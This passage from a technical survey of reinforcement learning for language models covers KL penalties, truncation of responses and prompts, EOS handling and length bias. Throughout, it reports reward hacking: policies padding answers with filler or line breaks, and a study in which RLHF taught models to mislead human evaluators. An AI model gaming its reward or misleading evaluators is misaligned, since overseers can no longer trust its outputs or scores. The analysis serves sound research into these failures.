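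The pull back towards the reference model can be weak. If clean stops fall from 90% to 80%, the KL divergence for that choice is 0.044, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.004 reward points. If they fall to 50%, the penalty is 0.05. The formula for π* assumes that training can set every probability separately, which is not possible in a real network. If improving s also damages u, a small gain in the score can outweigh the penalty.

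*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the response, while the KL penalty applies to each token. GRPO's penalty is different. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that, where training settles, it acts like a KL divergence with the policy and reference model swapped. With plain rewards, the swap changes the shares in the example from 58% and 64% to 57% and 63%, and the best unscored ending is still the reference model's. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds that GRPO's estimate of the penalty omits a correction needed when an older version of the policy wrote the samples.

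Mixing data from an earlier training stage into reinforcement learning can also protect what the reward leaves out. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares this method with a KL penalty in reinforcement learning on mathematics. The researchers measured how well the models still predicted held-out text from 24 parts of the earlier data. Models trained with the mixed-in data predicted this text better than the base model did, without a large reduction in mathematical performance. A KL penalty has no comparable way to improve unscored text, because it pulls the model toward the reference model.

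### Recipes without a KL penalty

Many recent recipes for reasoning models set β to zero, for several reasons:

- **The policy moves far away regardless.** DAPO drops the penalty because long-reasoning models diverge a great deal from the initial model, so its developers saw no need for the restriction. *Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral AI's reasoning models, reports that the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty, and that a copy of the reference model is not worth its computing cost.
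- **The reward stays accurate.** *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that a learned reward model is reliable only near the text it learned from, so the policy should stay close. A rule-based check has no such limit.
- **Memory is short.** The team behind *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, could not fit both the policy and the reference model on two H100 processors.
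- **The penalty limits exploration.** *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to answer quickly or stop reasoning early when it can. The base model rarely does either, so a penalty for leaving it would work against the aim.

These are reasonable grounds for letting the scored behaviour change, but they don't establish what happens to unscored behaviour. The check in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives 1 point if a response contains the correct final answer. Even if it always judges the answer correctly, it can leave everything written afterwards unscored. The argument that the policy diverges anyway is also weaker for an unscored ending. A penalty too small to restrain the scored behaviour s can still determine the best unscored ending u, because no reward counteracts the penalty on u.

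Most of these recipes keep clipping, but clipping compares the policy only with a recent version of itself, and that version is updated as training proceeds. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten rounds ends up about six times as likely.

The measured effects of removing the penalty vary. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found small differences. Without the penalty, GRPO's average accuracy rose from 53.4% to 54.0% and its average response length from 763 to 779 tokens. With another version of the algorithm, accuracy fell slightly and responses became shorter. But accuracy and length would miss most changes in the quality of unscored text. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a policy without the penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant output, but presents this as a risk rather than a result.

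*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model made entropy collapse and the reward eventually crash. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term got worse over training when the only reward came at the end. The KL term in that experiment measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest samples, not from a frozen reference model. Such a term can steady training, but it does not pull an unscored ending back toward a fixed reference.

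A penalty also does not fix a flawed score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found similar reward hacking of an AI judge at every penalty weight it tested.

The table gives the expected result for each position of u, leaving aside sampling noise and the side effects of shared weights.

| Position of u | KL penalty | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| After s | None, or only on s | The reward gives no push in any direction. Every ending is equally good, and nothing reverses drift. |
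| After s | Covers u | The best ending is the reference model's, including its faults. The pull towards it is weak for small changes. |
| Before s, and affects the score | None | Openings that lead to higher scores become more likely for as long as they keep an advantage. |
| Before s, and affects the score | Covers u | The same openings gain, but the reference model limits how much: from 50% to 58% at β = 1 in the example, and to 64% at β = 0.1. |
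| Before s, with no effect on the score | None | The same as for text after s without a penalty. |
| Before s, with no effect on the score | Covers u | The relative probabilities of equally useful openings stay as they are in the reference model. |

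## Truncation: cut-off answers and missing context

Truncation means cutting a text at a fixed length or marker before a model or grader reads it. Engineers do it to save memory and computing time, or to make raters' work easier. When the end of a response is cut off before grading, it goes unscored and can drift during training. Truncation can also remove part of the prompt, so the policy may lack facts it needs to answer correctly, or the grader may lack facts it needs to check the answer.

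### OpenAI's 2019 pipeline

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue passages from books in a chosen style, either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. Each passage had 32 to 64 tokens. A training step went as follows:

1. The policy wrote 24 tokens.
2. The code looked for the first full stop from about token 16 onward and replaced everything after it with padding, a filler token that carries no meaning.
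3. The reward model read the passage together with the shortened continuation and gave one score.
4. If the continuation had no full stop in that range, the code replaced the score with −1.
5. The code subtracted a KL penalty, and PPO updated the policy.

Ziegler and colleagues cut continuations at a full stop so that the raters, who chose the best of four, would not have to compare fragments. They call this rule a crude approximation of the end of a sentence, but good enough to make the raters' task somewhat easier. Even the full stop in "Mr." could satisfy it. For summaries they used a line break instead, which had to fall between tokens 55 and 75.

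The raters judged only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. It therefore matters whether the penalty covered the tokens discarded after the cut. The published descriptions suggest that it did, though neither discusses those tokens directly. The paper applies the penalty to the whole fixed-length response, with no exemption for tokens after the cut. Hugging Face's account of the code describes a penalty computed token by token from the sampled response and mentions no exemption either.

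If the penalty covered the tail tokens, it was the only part of the reward that depended on their content. The software adjusted β during training to hold the total KL divergence near a target, which was 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive text. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence computed with natural logarithms.) Six nats over 24 tokens is an average of 0.25 per token. A policy that let its tail drift would have used part of this allowance on text that could not raise its score.

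The code appears to have credited the score to a token the reward model had not read. In Hugging Face's worked example, the code adds the score to the penalty on the last token of the response. If a 24-token response were cut at token 18 for scoring, the score would go to token 24. This makes the learning signal noisier, but it still does not favour any particular text after the cut.

The unscored text after the cutoff did no harm in the experiments, because the continuations that people evaluated were truncated in the same way. It would have mattered to someone who used the trained model without truncation.

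### Why a response without an EOS token has no proper score

Full stops are an unreliable sign of where an answer ends, and later systems had the model mark the end with an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. In Hugging Face's reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, every summary in the comparison data ends with this token. The reward model computes a score after each token, but the training loss uses only the score at the EOS token.

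In one example from the reproduction, the reward model's output is −4.87 after the first token, mostly stays between about −4 and −7, and rises at the end to 0.24 after the final question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token. Only the 0.65 is a score, and the earlier outputs are by-products of training the model to get the last one right. In the reproduction, these earlier outputs were almost always negative, whichever policy wrote the summary.

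If a summary reaches the length limit without an EOS token, the software can still read the reward model's score at the last token. But the comparisons didn't train the score at that position to track quality, which is why Hugging Face calls the reward undefined in this case. The score will probably be low, but this isn't guaranteed, and training will push the policy toward any cut-off summaries that score well.

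The repair is known as the EOS trick. The policy samples a fixed number of tokens, 53 in the reproduction, and the code cuts the response at the first EOS token and scores what remains. If there is no EOS token, the response gets a score of −1. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had done this in 2020, partly because the summaries from its released model always ended with an EOS token and had fewer than 48 tokens. The trick gives every response a defined score and discourages summaries that don't finish within the token limit.

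How severe a penalty of −1 is depends on the scale of the other scores. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the reward model so that the initial model's responses had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of −1 was therefore one standard deviation below average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of ordinary continuations would have scored below −1, and each would have received a higher score with no full stop.

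The same thing can happen with summaries. Hugging Face set the average score of human-written summaries to 0, but individual scores varied widely. For one post, its largest reward model gave −1.7 to the human-written summary and −3.4 to a finished summary from the model before reinforcement learning. It gave −6.7 to the output of the base model, which repeated "You're in a relationship with someone" with small variations until it ran out of tokens. Under the EOS trick, this looping text would get −1 and outrank both finished summaries. The problem is worst early in training and on prompts where the policy does badly. It shrinks as training raises typical scores. After PPO, the policy's summary of the same post scored 2.9.

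The *PPO Trainer* documentation for the current version of TRL, Hugging Face's training library, instead recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any response that does not end with an EOS token. A bad unfinished response then no longer jumps to −1. But the original score is read at some other token, so if the reward model learned only from EOS tokens, that score is undefined, and subtracting from it doesn't fix that. Giving unfinished responses a fixed score below anything a finished response is likely to get would avoid both problems. TRL's penalty is also off by default, although the example commands in the documentation turn it on.

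### How a model fails to learn to stop

The EOS trick depends on the policy sometimes producing an EOS token. A common shortcut in supervised fine-tuning, the preceding stage, which trains the model on example answers, can prevent this.

Training software processes texts in batches and pads the shorter ones to a common length. GPT-2 has no padding token because its pretraining joined texts end to end, with EOS tokens between them, and cut the result into equal blocks. Many programmers therefore reuse the EOS token as padding. To keep the model from learning to write padding, the software masks every position that holds the padding token when it computes the loss. If padding and EOS are the same token, this masks the real EOS token as well.

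Suppose an example summary has 30 tokens. Fine-tuning should then include the term

−log π(EOS | prompt and the 30 tokens)

which raises the probability of stopping there. The mask deletes this term from every example. The model learns how to write each word of a summary but gets no training on what to do after the last one, and it keeps whatever tendency to stop it had from pretraining. Hugging Face warns that a model trained this way often goes on writing summary text without stopping. With a separate padding token, its own models always learned to end their summaries.

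This is the same kind of indifference as in an unscored ending, but here a supervised loss causes it. Reinforcement learning may not fix it. If the policy almost never produces an EOS token within 53 tokens, nearly every response gets −1, and such uniform scores provide almost no learning signal.

Using the same token for padding and EOS can also shift the position where the software reads the score. Hugging Face's reward model locates the EOS token by finding the first padding token and stepping back one position. If the two tokens are identical, it finds the EOS token first and steps back to the last word of the summary. This does little damage if the same shift occurs both when the reward model is trained and when it is used. If the shift occurs in only one of these stages, the policy trains on scores read from a position that the reward model wasn't trained to score.

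### Over-long answers in reasoning models

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so many of their responses hit the length limit. An automatic check usually finds no final answer in a cut-off response and scores it as wrong. This penalises sound reasoning that needed more room as well as endless rambling. The DAPO recipe includes a filter and a soft penalty for such cases.

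The filter leaves over-long responses out of the loss, so they do not update the policy directly. The soft penalty lowers the reward instead. Mintlify's copy of the TRL documentation describes it as a deduction that grows linearly over a window just before the maximum length. With a maximum of 100 tokens and a window of 20, a response of 80 tokens gets no penalty, one of 90 gets half the full penalty, and one of 100 gets the full penalty. So a correct answer of 90 tokens scores lower than a correct answer of 70.

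In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the practitioner kalomaze argues that the filter is a mistake. (A rollout is a sampled response.) Users do not filter out long answers, so a policy trained only on answers that finish in time is not trained for the conditions it will be used in. Filtered responses also have no effect on the loss, so training does not discourage the policy from producing more like them.

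This is nearly right, but the details matter. According to kalomaze, DAPO compares the responses in a group first and removes the over-long ones afterward. Suppose a group has one correct answer, one wrong answer and two over-long responses that score 0. GRPO's rule gives these updates:

| Response | Score | Over-long counted as failures | Filtered after the comparison | Filtered before the comparison |
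|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, correct | 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1 |
| Finished, wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Over-long | 0 | −0.58 | none | none |
| Over-long | 0 | −0.58 | none | none |

If the software filters before the comparison, the updates to finished responses add up to 0, and there is no push towards finishing. If it filters afterward, the updates add up to +1.15. The over-long responses lowered the average, so the finished ones look better than average as a group and become more likely, which leaves some pressure to finish. Averaged over many samples, and ignoring clipping, this pressure equals the pressure from counting over-long responses as failures, multiplied by the share of responses that are over-long. If half of them run over, half of the pressure is left, but if one in a hundred does, only a hundredth is left, so the filter does very little to remove the last few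 over-long responses.

kalomaze treats the mixed procedure as a fault in its own right, because over-long responses count in the average and then vanish. The numbers bear this out to some extent: the correct answer gets a larger push than it would if the over-long responses had never existed, and the wrong one gets a smaller one.

There is little direct evidence on how much harm the filter does. kalomaze's main example is Open-R1, a Hugging Face project whose team called the filter essential to stability. The team later reported that rewards kept rising while results on separate tests got worse, and suspected a mismatch between training and testing. It eventually attributed the problem to small batches, after raising the batch size from 32 prompts to 128 seemed to stop the collapse. kalomaze finds the same charts less reassuring and suspects the filter, since harder problems tend to need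 longer reasoning and the filter removes those long attempts. But kalomaze admits that too many confounding factors prevent proof, and no comparison with and without the filter settles the question.

Practitioners seem to have moved towards the penalty. According to the documentation of verl, a widely used training library, as quoted by kalomaze, most of the DAPO experiments, including the best one, ran without the filter because it overlapped with the soft penalty. verl's *Reward Loop* page offers a DAPO option that includes the over-long penalty, and TRL has a ready-made function for it. But according to kalomaze, many public versions of DAPO skip the penalty, and some of those keep the filter. That is the worst combination, because the penalty changes the reward while the filter mostly removes information. kalomaze would accept using the penalty alone or counting cut-off responses as failures.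 Another option is to fine-tune the model on shorter reasoning before reinforcement learning starts.

### Reward models trained on half a response

All of these methods treat the end of a response as something a grader ought to read. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested how much reward models learn from it. They took three sets of human or AI preferences, cut every response to its first part, and trained reward models based on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They then measured how often each reward model preferred the better response in RewardBench, a standard test. The results, in percent, were:

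| Training data and test | Full text | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, overall | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Skywork, chat only | 80.7 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Skywork, reasoning only | 70.4 | 77.7 | 81.0 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| UltraFeedback, overall | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow, overall | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |

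On the Skywork data, reward models trained on the first 40% or 50% of each response did as well overall as one trained on full responses, at about 76%. In the paper's example, which asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, one response opens with the right answer and the other with the wrong one, so the first sentence is enough to choose between them and the explanations add little.

With 40% of the text, the overall figure combines a 10-point drop in accuracy on chat with an 11-point rise on reasoning. The improvement on the RLHFlow data also came almost entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 60% to 84% with half the text. Qi and colleagues suggest that late text adds noise. That might be true of the reasoning examples, but the drop in chat accuracy on Skywork looks more like the result of losing useful information.

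The same paper also trained a policy directly on the truncated comparisons, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate against a standard baseline was 24.9% with full responses, 25.2% with half and 21.1% with a quarter. The untrained model scored 21.5%, so training on a quarter of the text did not improve the win rate. Compared token by token, a DPO-trained model and its reference model differed most at the start of a response and less and less as it went on.

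These experiments don't show that graders can safely ignore late text. In existing data, a response that begins well usually goes on well, since the same model wrote both halves and the second half depends on the first. A reward model can then predict people's choices from the opening alone. Optimisation can break that link, because training against a score based on openings rewards a policy for improving its openings but not for maintaining the rest. The correlation in the old data therefore doesn't predict what the policy will do. The relevant test would have been to train a policy by reinforcement learning against the truncated reward models, which Qi and colleagues did not do.

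The truncated comparisons also cannot teach a reward model that an unfinished answer is bad, because both responses in each pair stop partway through. The model could therefore fail to penalize the runaway responses that the EOS trick is meant to prevent.

Qi and colleagues cut each response to a percentage of its length rather than to a fixed number of tokens, so a response twice as long as its rival was still twice as long after the cut. Earlier work had found that reward models rely heavily on length, so some of the signal that survived may have come from length rather than the quality of the opening. Qi and colleagues call alignment on truncated data shallow and warn that it may improve the metrics while moving further from what people value.

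### When the prompt is cut

Truncating a prompt need not mislead the policy or the grader if both are given the same shortened version. Ziegler and colleagues cut news articles and Reddit posts to 500 tokens, then back to the last line break, and raters judged summaries of the remaining text. In Hugging Face's reproduction of the later work, this kind of truncation removed the last paragraph of a 519-token post, leaving 449 tokens. The policy did not receive the end of the post, but a summary that left it out could still get a fair score.

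A well-known study of deceptive behaviour had a more serious problem of this kind. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators without making them better at the task. In one experiment, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote programs. The paper said that this behaviour emerged from a standard RLHF pipeline, whereas earlier studies had set out to produce it.

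Other researchers later tried to build on the question-answering experiment and found that its code left information out of both models' inputs. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of the story, although its underlying model, Llama 2, could take 4,096. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples.

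These cuts caused different problems. Without the story, the reward model could not check which answer was right, so it could reward only what made an argument sound convincing. This is the partial view described earlier, in which a judge has to guess at whatever is hidden. The policy usually had no way to find the right answer. It had enough information about 12% of the time. If it answered correctly in those cases and guessed in the rest, its accuracy would be 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5, or 56%. In the original experiment, accuracy was about 52% before RLHF and about 50% after. When the researchers re-ran the original setup, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The starting model supplied with the code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

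To fix the setup, the researchers then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, a model that can read far longer texts. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy and reward now rose together during RLHF, with accuracy increasing from 49% to about 70%.

The new format put the answer last, so some early responses hit the token limit before reaching it. Accuracy dipped for about 75 steps, until the policy learned to finish in time. Training corrected this because a missing answer affected the score.

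In one further run, the researchers restored both cuts but kept the new model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the policy needs the story. But the original paper's pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing context alone therefore cannot explain the original finding, and either the older model or the original instructions must also have contributed. The researchers did not test those two separately. Each run took eight A100 processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

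So the re-analysis supports a narrower conclusion than its summary, which at one point attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing context. Full stories made a large difference to accuracy, but it is unknown what turned a useless policy into one that got worse as its reward rose. The definition of reward hacking is also open to question, because the researchers counted only falling accuracy. A policy that learns to argue more persuasively for random guesses gains reward without serving the goal, even if its accuracy doesn't change.

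Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the reward model flawed on purpose, to simulate people who have too little time to check a long text. Earlier research on AI debate had also used judges who could not read the whole story. They said they had not prompted the model to deceive people, fine-tuned it to do so or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and they argued that a hackable reward does not by itself make the deception intentional. They also said that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, even if the largest laboratories can.

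The point about hurried judges has some merit. In the 2019 summarisation experiments, people preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. The policy mostly copied whole sentences, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were just checking for copied text because it was quick. It is therefore realistic to study a grader who does not consult the source. But the judges in the debate research had help that this reward model lacked, such as a tool that verified quotations. Wen and colleagues also did not mention in their paper that their reward model never saw the story.

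The defence works less well for the policy. Hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer the question removes the honest way to score highly and leaves only persuasion to learn, rather than simulating a hurried judge. A company that trains on shortened documents to save money could make the same mistake. The experiment would then match its situation fairly well, but as a warning about truncation, not about RLHF in general.

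The researchers did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They also did not retrain with the second reward model, which Wen and colleagues had built for the question-answering task and whose input also left out the story. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. The researchers suggest that the token limit could have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to check, because longer programs risked being cut off and failing their tests. They would be surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment to check.

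## Length: padding, filler and collapse

A grader that reads a whole response can still mistake its length for quality. Longer answers often contain more information, so people rate them slightly higher on average, and a reward model learns to treat length as a sign of a good answer. Training then makes responses longer than the ones raters compared, and the extra words may add nothing. Conversely, when the reward gives no weight to an explanation, the explanation can shrink to almost nothing.

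### How a slight preference becomes a strong cue

People find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness, as Wang and colleagues explain. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues measured how this preference affected training on three sets of data:

- WebGPT has about 20,000 human comparisons of long answers to general questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, ranked by the upvotes they received online.
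- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them under an instruction such as to be unhelpful, and the instructions determine which reply counts as better.

For each set, they trained a reward model and then a policy, using PPO and starting from Llama-7B, a small language model from Meta.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
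| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain explained by length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

The WebGPT raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

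To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs, it kept scoring the two answers almost equally. When it became confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, including in most of the cases where it was confidently wrong. Length seems to have been one of the few features it could learn easily. The imbalance in the data was not the only cause, because the correlation on RLCD was still 0.62 after the researchers removed pairs until longer answers no longer had an advantage.

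Even a weak length cue can have a large effect, because the policy can keep making its answers longer. Suppose the answers in a pair differ by 50 tokens and the longer one wins 55.7% of the time. A reward model that predicted this from length alone would score the longer answer 0.23 points higher. If the score keeps rising at the same rate, adding 500 tokens raises it by 2.3 points, which corresponds to a predicted 91% chance that a person would prefer the longer answer. But no rater compared answers that far apart in length, and many might have preferred the shorter one.

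### How much of the gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues estimated the share in the last row of the table by sorting responses by length into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward before and after PPO within each group. Any gain between responses of similar length must come from something other than length. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 between responses of similar length.

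The WebGPT figure is somewhat uncertain because few responses after PPO were short enough to compare with the earlier ones. In a second run, with a stronger KL penalty that kept responses shorter, 15% of the gain remained among responses of similar length. The share for Stack may be lower partly because its responses were already close to the length limit before PPO, which left the policy little room to gain by writing more.

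The researchers then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

This reward is highest when the response has exactly L tokens. L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, compared each policy's responses with those of the starting model. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

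| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length formula and no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward model. This does not mean that the annotators rewarded length alone, even though AlpacaFarm may have its own length bias. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight responses produced longer text than training on the formula did, but that text won less often.

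Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition. Repetitive text is unlikely under the reference model, so a policy that has to write more while staying close to that model may add description instead. The results for WebGPT and RLCD fit this explanation, since policies trained without the penalty wrote longer responses that won less often. The formula doesn't measure quality, so the reference model largely determined what the extra text was like.

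### AI judges and newer reward models

The 2023 experiments used small models and noisy data, but the problem persists with later graders. Wang and colleagues report that process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning, give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. They also describe reasoning models that learn to produce repetitive thoughts or pointless self-corrections, which can look like careful work.

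*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards for training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on mathematics, code, translation and chat. It reports that policies trained on scores from a GPT-5 judge consistently wrote about 30% more than policies trained partly on rule-based checks.

The measured lengths of the judge-trained policies suggest an even larger difference. They wrote 33% and 37% more than their starting models, and 43% and 48% more than policies trained with the paper's own system, which chooses or writes a suitable check for each prompt. Each judge-trained policy had the highest chat scores for its starting model, but GPT-5, the judge used in training, also assigned those scores. If it gave long answers higher scores in training, it probably did so in the test too, so the scores cannot show whether the extra text helped.

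The strong trend towards length in the 2023 experiments does not hold for every reward model or every policy. Feng and colleagues also trained policies with four existing reward models. All four shortened the Llama model's responses, while two shortened the Qwen model's responses and two lengthened them.

### How the optimiser can favour length

Training can change response length even when the score does not depend on length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model released in 2025, wrote longer and longer responses during reinforcement learning, and many people took this as a sign of improving reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the model's training method, GRPO, may have caused part of the increase.

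GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage A. The standard formula then averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses. A token in a response of |y| tokens therefore has a weight of

A/|y|

Suppose half the responses in a group are correct, so each wrong response has an advantage of −1. Two wrong responses are identical for 99 tokens. At the next token, one ends and the other continues with 900 tokens of rambling.

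| | Stops at 100 tokens | Continues to 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | −1 | −1 |
| Weight per token, divided by length | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Weight per token, without the division | −1 | −1 |

With the division, the decision to ramble gets a tenth of the penalty for stopping. If the policy chooses each option half the time, a sampled stop changes the log-odds of rambling by +0.005 and a sampled ramble changes them by −0.0005, in units of the step size. The average change is +0.00225, so rambling becomes more likely even though both responses have the same score. Without the division, the two changes are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, as expected for unscored text at the end of a response.

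For correct answers, the advantage is positive and the effect reverses, so training favours stopping early. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the two effects cancel on average if the policy rambles equally often and for equally long after correct and wrong answers. The division produces a lasting change only if the policy can behave differently when it is likely to be wrong, for instance on hard questions or after a confused start. Its wrong answers can then get longer while its correct ones get shorter.

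*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the contributions from correct and wrong responses as generally balanced in GRPO, so the length bias has little effect. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that computes probability ratios for whole responses instead of single tokens. GSPO also clips whole responses, which excludes many more tokens from the update and could upset the balance.

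Several experiments support the idea that wrong answers drive the growth:

- *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler training method. The version that learned from both correct and wrong responses produced longer outputs than the one that learned only from correct responses.
- *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong responses tended to be much longer than correct ones when it trained a small Qwen model with GRPO's averaging. This is weaker evidence, because hard questions can lead to both long responses and wrong ones.
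- *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removed the division by length and found that wrong responses no longer kept growing, while reasoning performance held up. The modified method, Dr. GRPO, also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the length term completely.

The Dr. GRPO paper found the same averaging in every popular open-source PPO implementation it examined, although PPO's formula does not include it. The paper suggests that programmers may have carried it over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length, so dividing by length treats them all alike.

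DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so in the example every token in both responses would have the same weight. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a since-updated survey, lists seven other methods that leave out the division by length. The drawback of leaving it out is that a long response contributes many more terms to the update than a short one. Ding and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper, cited in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026), that no method based on outcome rewards can be both unbiased and unaffected by length.

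Dividing by length does not explain every case of growth. *Ring-Zero* tracked easy questions that its model answered correctly on the first attempt. The division should have shortened these correct answers, but they grew longer throughout training. The paper suggests that the model had learned to write more because this was a safer way to earn reward. Habits learned on hard questions could also have spread to easy ones through the shared weights.

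*Ring-Zero* also reports growth in an unscored ending. Under a loose format rule, the model added meaningless text to the end of its responses, which quickly became longer while the reward did not improve. A stricter rule, which required an EOS token right after the final closing tag, prevented this.

### When explanations collapse

If the reward depends only on a final label, responses can become shorter instead of longer. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models to decide whether posts and accounts on Meta's platforms broke its rules. The models worked through the relevant policies step by step and then gave a label. When the reward depended on whether the label was correct, the average explanation shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some responses contained almost no explanation before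 the "True" or "False" label.

Liu and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which the model takes a shortcut to the label. However, as with any opening text that the reward does not score, the reward should favour a shorter explanation only if it leads to the correct label more often. Otherwise, other factors can determine the length.

The training settings may have contributed to the shortening. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty, so nothing penalised the model for moving away from its original, longer explanations. They also normalised updates in the style of GSPO to reduce length bias, but *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that GSPO does not remove this bias and that high accuracy makes responses shorter. Another possible cause is that long explanations sometimes led the model away from a correct label. The experiments do not separate these causes.

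The collapse also made one measure of quality misleading. An automatic check found fewer factual errors as training went on, but Liu and colleagues attribute this largely to the explanations containing fewer factual statements. For example, if each statement has a 2% chance of being wrong, cutting an explanation from 20 statements to 3 lowers its chance of containing an error from 33% to 6%.

Researchers at Zoom saw a similar decline in a model that answers questions about images. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (Gulhane and Indurthi, 2025) reports that the accuracy reward rose during training while responses became steadily shorter and often incomplete. A penalty for wrong answers shorter than the shortest correct one kept the length stable.

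### When length itself earns reward

Rewarding longer explanations to counter collapse can produce filler. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer questions about charts and explain their reasoning. One part of the reward gave 1 point to responses of 150 to 400 tokens and 0 to all others. Some models reached the target length by writing strings of line breaks or repeating the same reasoning step.

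Under this rule, a line break counts as much as a word of useful reasoning. Sinha and colleagues saw the problem most often in smaller models that did not reliably explain their reasoning before training and then suddenly had to write much more. It usually appeared early, and some runs never recovered. In the 2023 experiments, a KL penalty seems to have turned a demand for length into useful description. Sinha and colleagues' method also includes a KL penalty, so the penalty does not always have this effect. They reduced the problem by giving partial credit for shorter responses and no credit for long runs of line breaks.

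A reward can also encourage length without measuring it. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the emotions a person shows in a video. The reward compared the list with labels from human annotators and ignored synonyms. An extra word could produce a match, and a redundant one was not penalized, so the model learned to write long lists of overlapping emotions.

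The test, like the reward, did not account for padding. Lian and colleagues tried three penalties for extra words, and all three stopped the long lists. Test scores with a penalty were 67.6 to 68.1, slightly below the 68.4 without one, so anyone choosing by score alone would have picked the model with the worst padding.

Whether responses get longer or shorter therefore depends on what the reward tracks. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tested this more directly with a continuous score that favoured short responses. The researchers used the same training setup with four versions of the score, each with more of this bias removed. Average length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34%, in that order. Correcting for length alone can also shift the pressure to another feature, a problem that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines.

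### When longer answers are better

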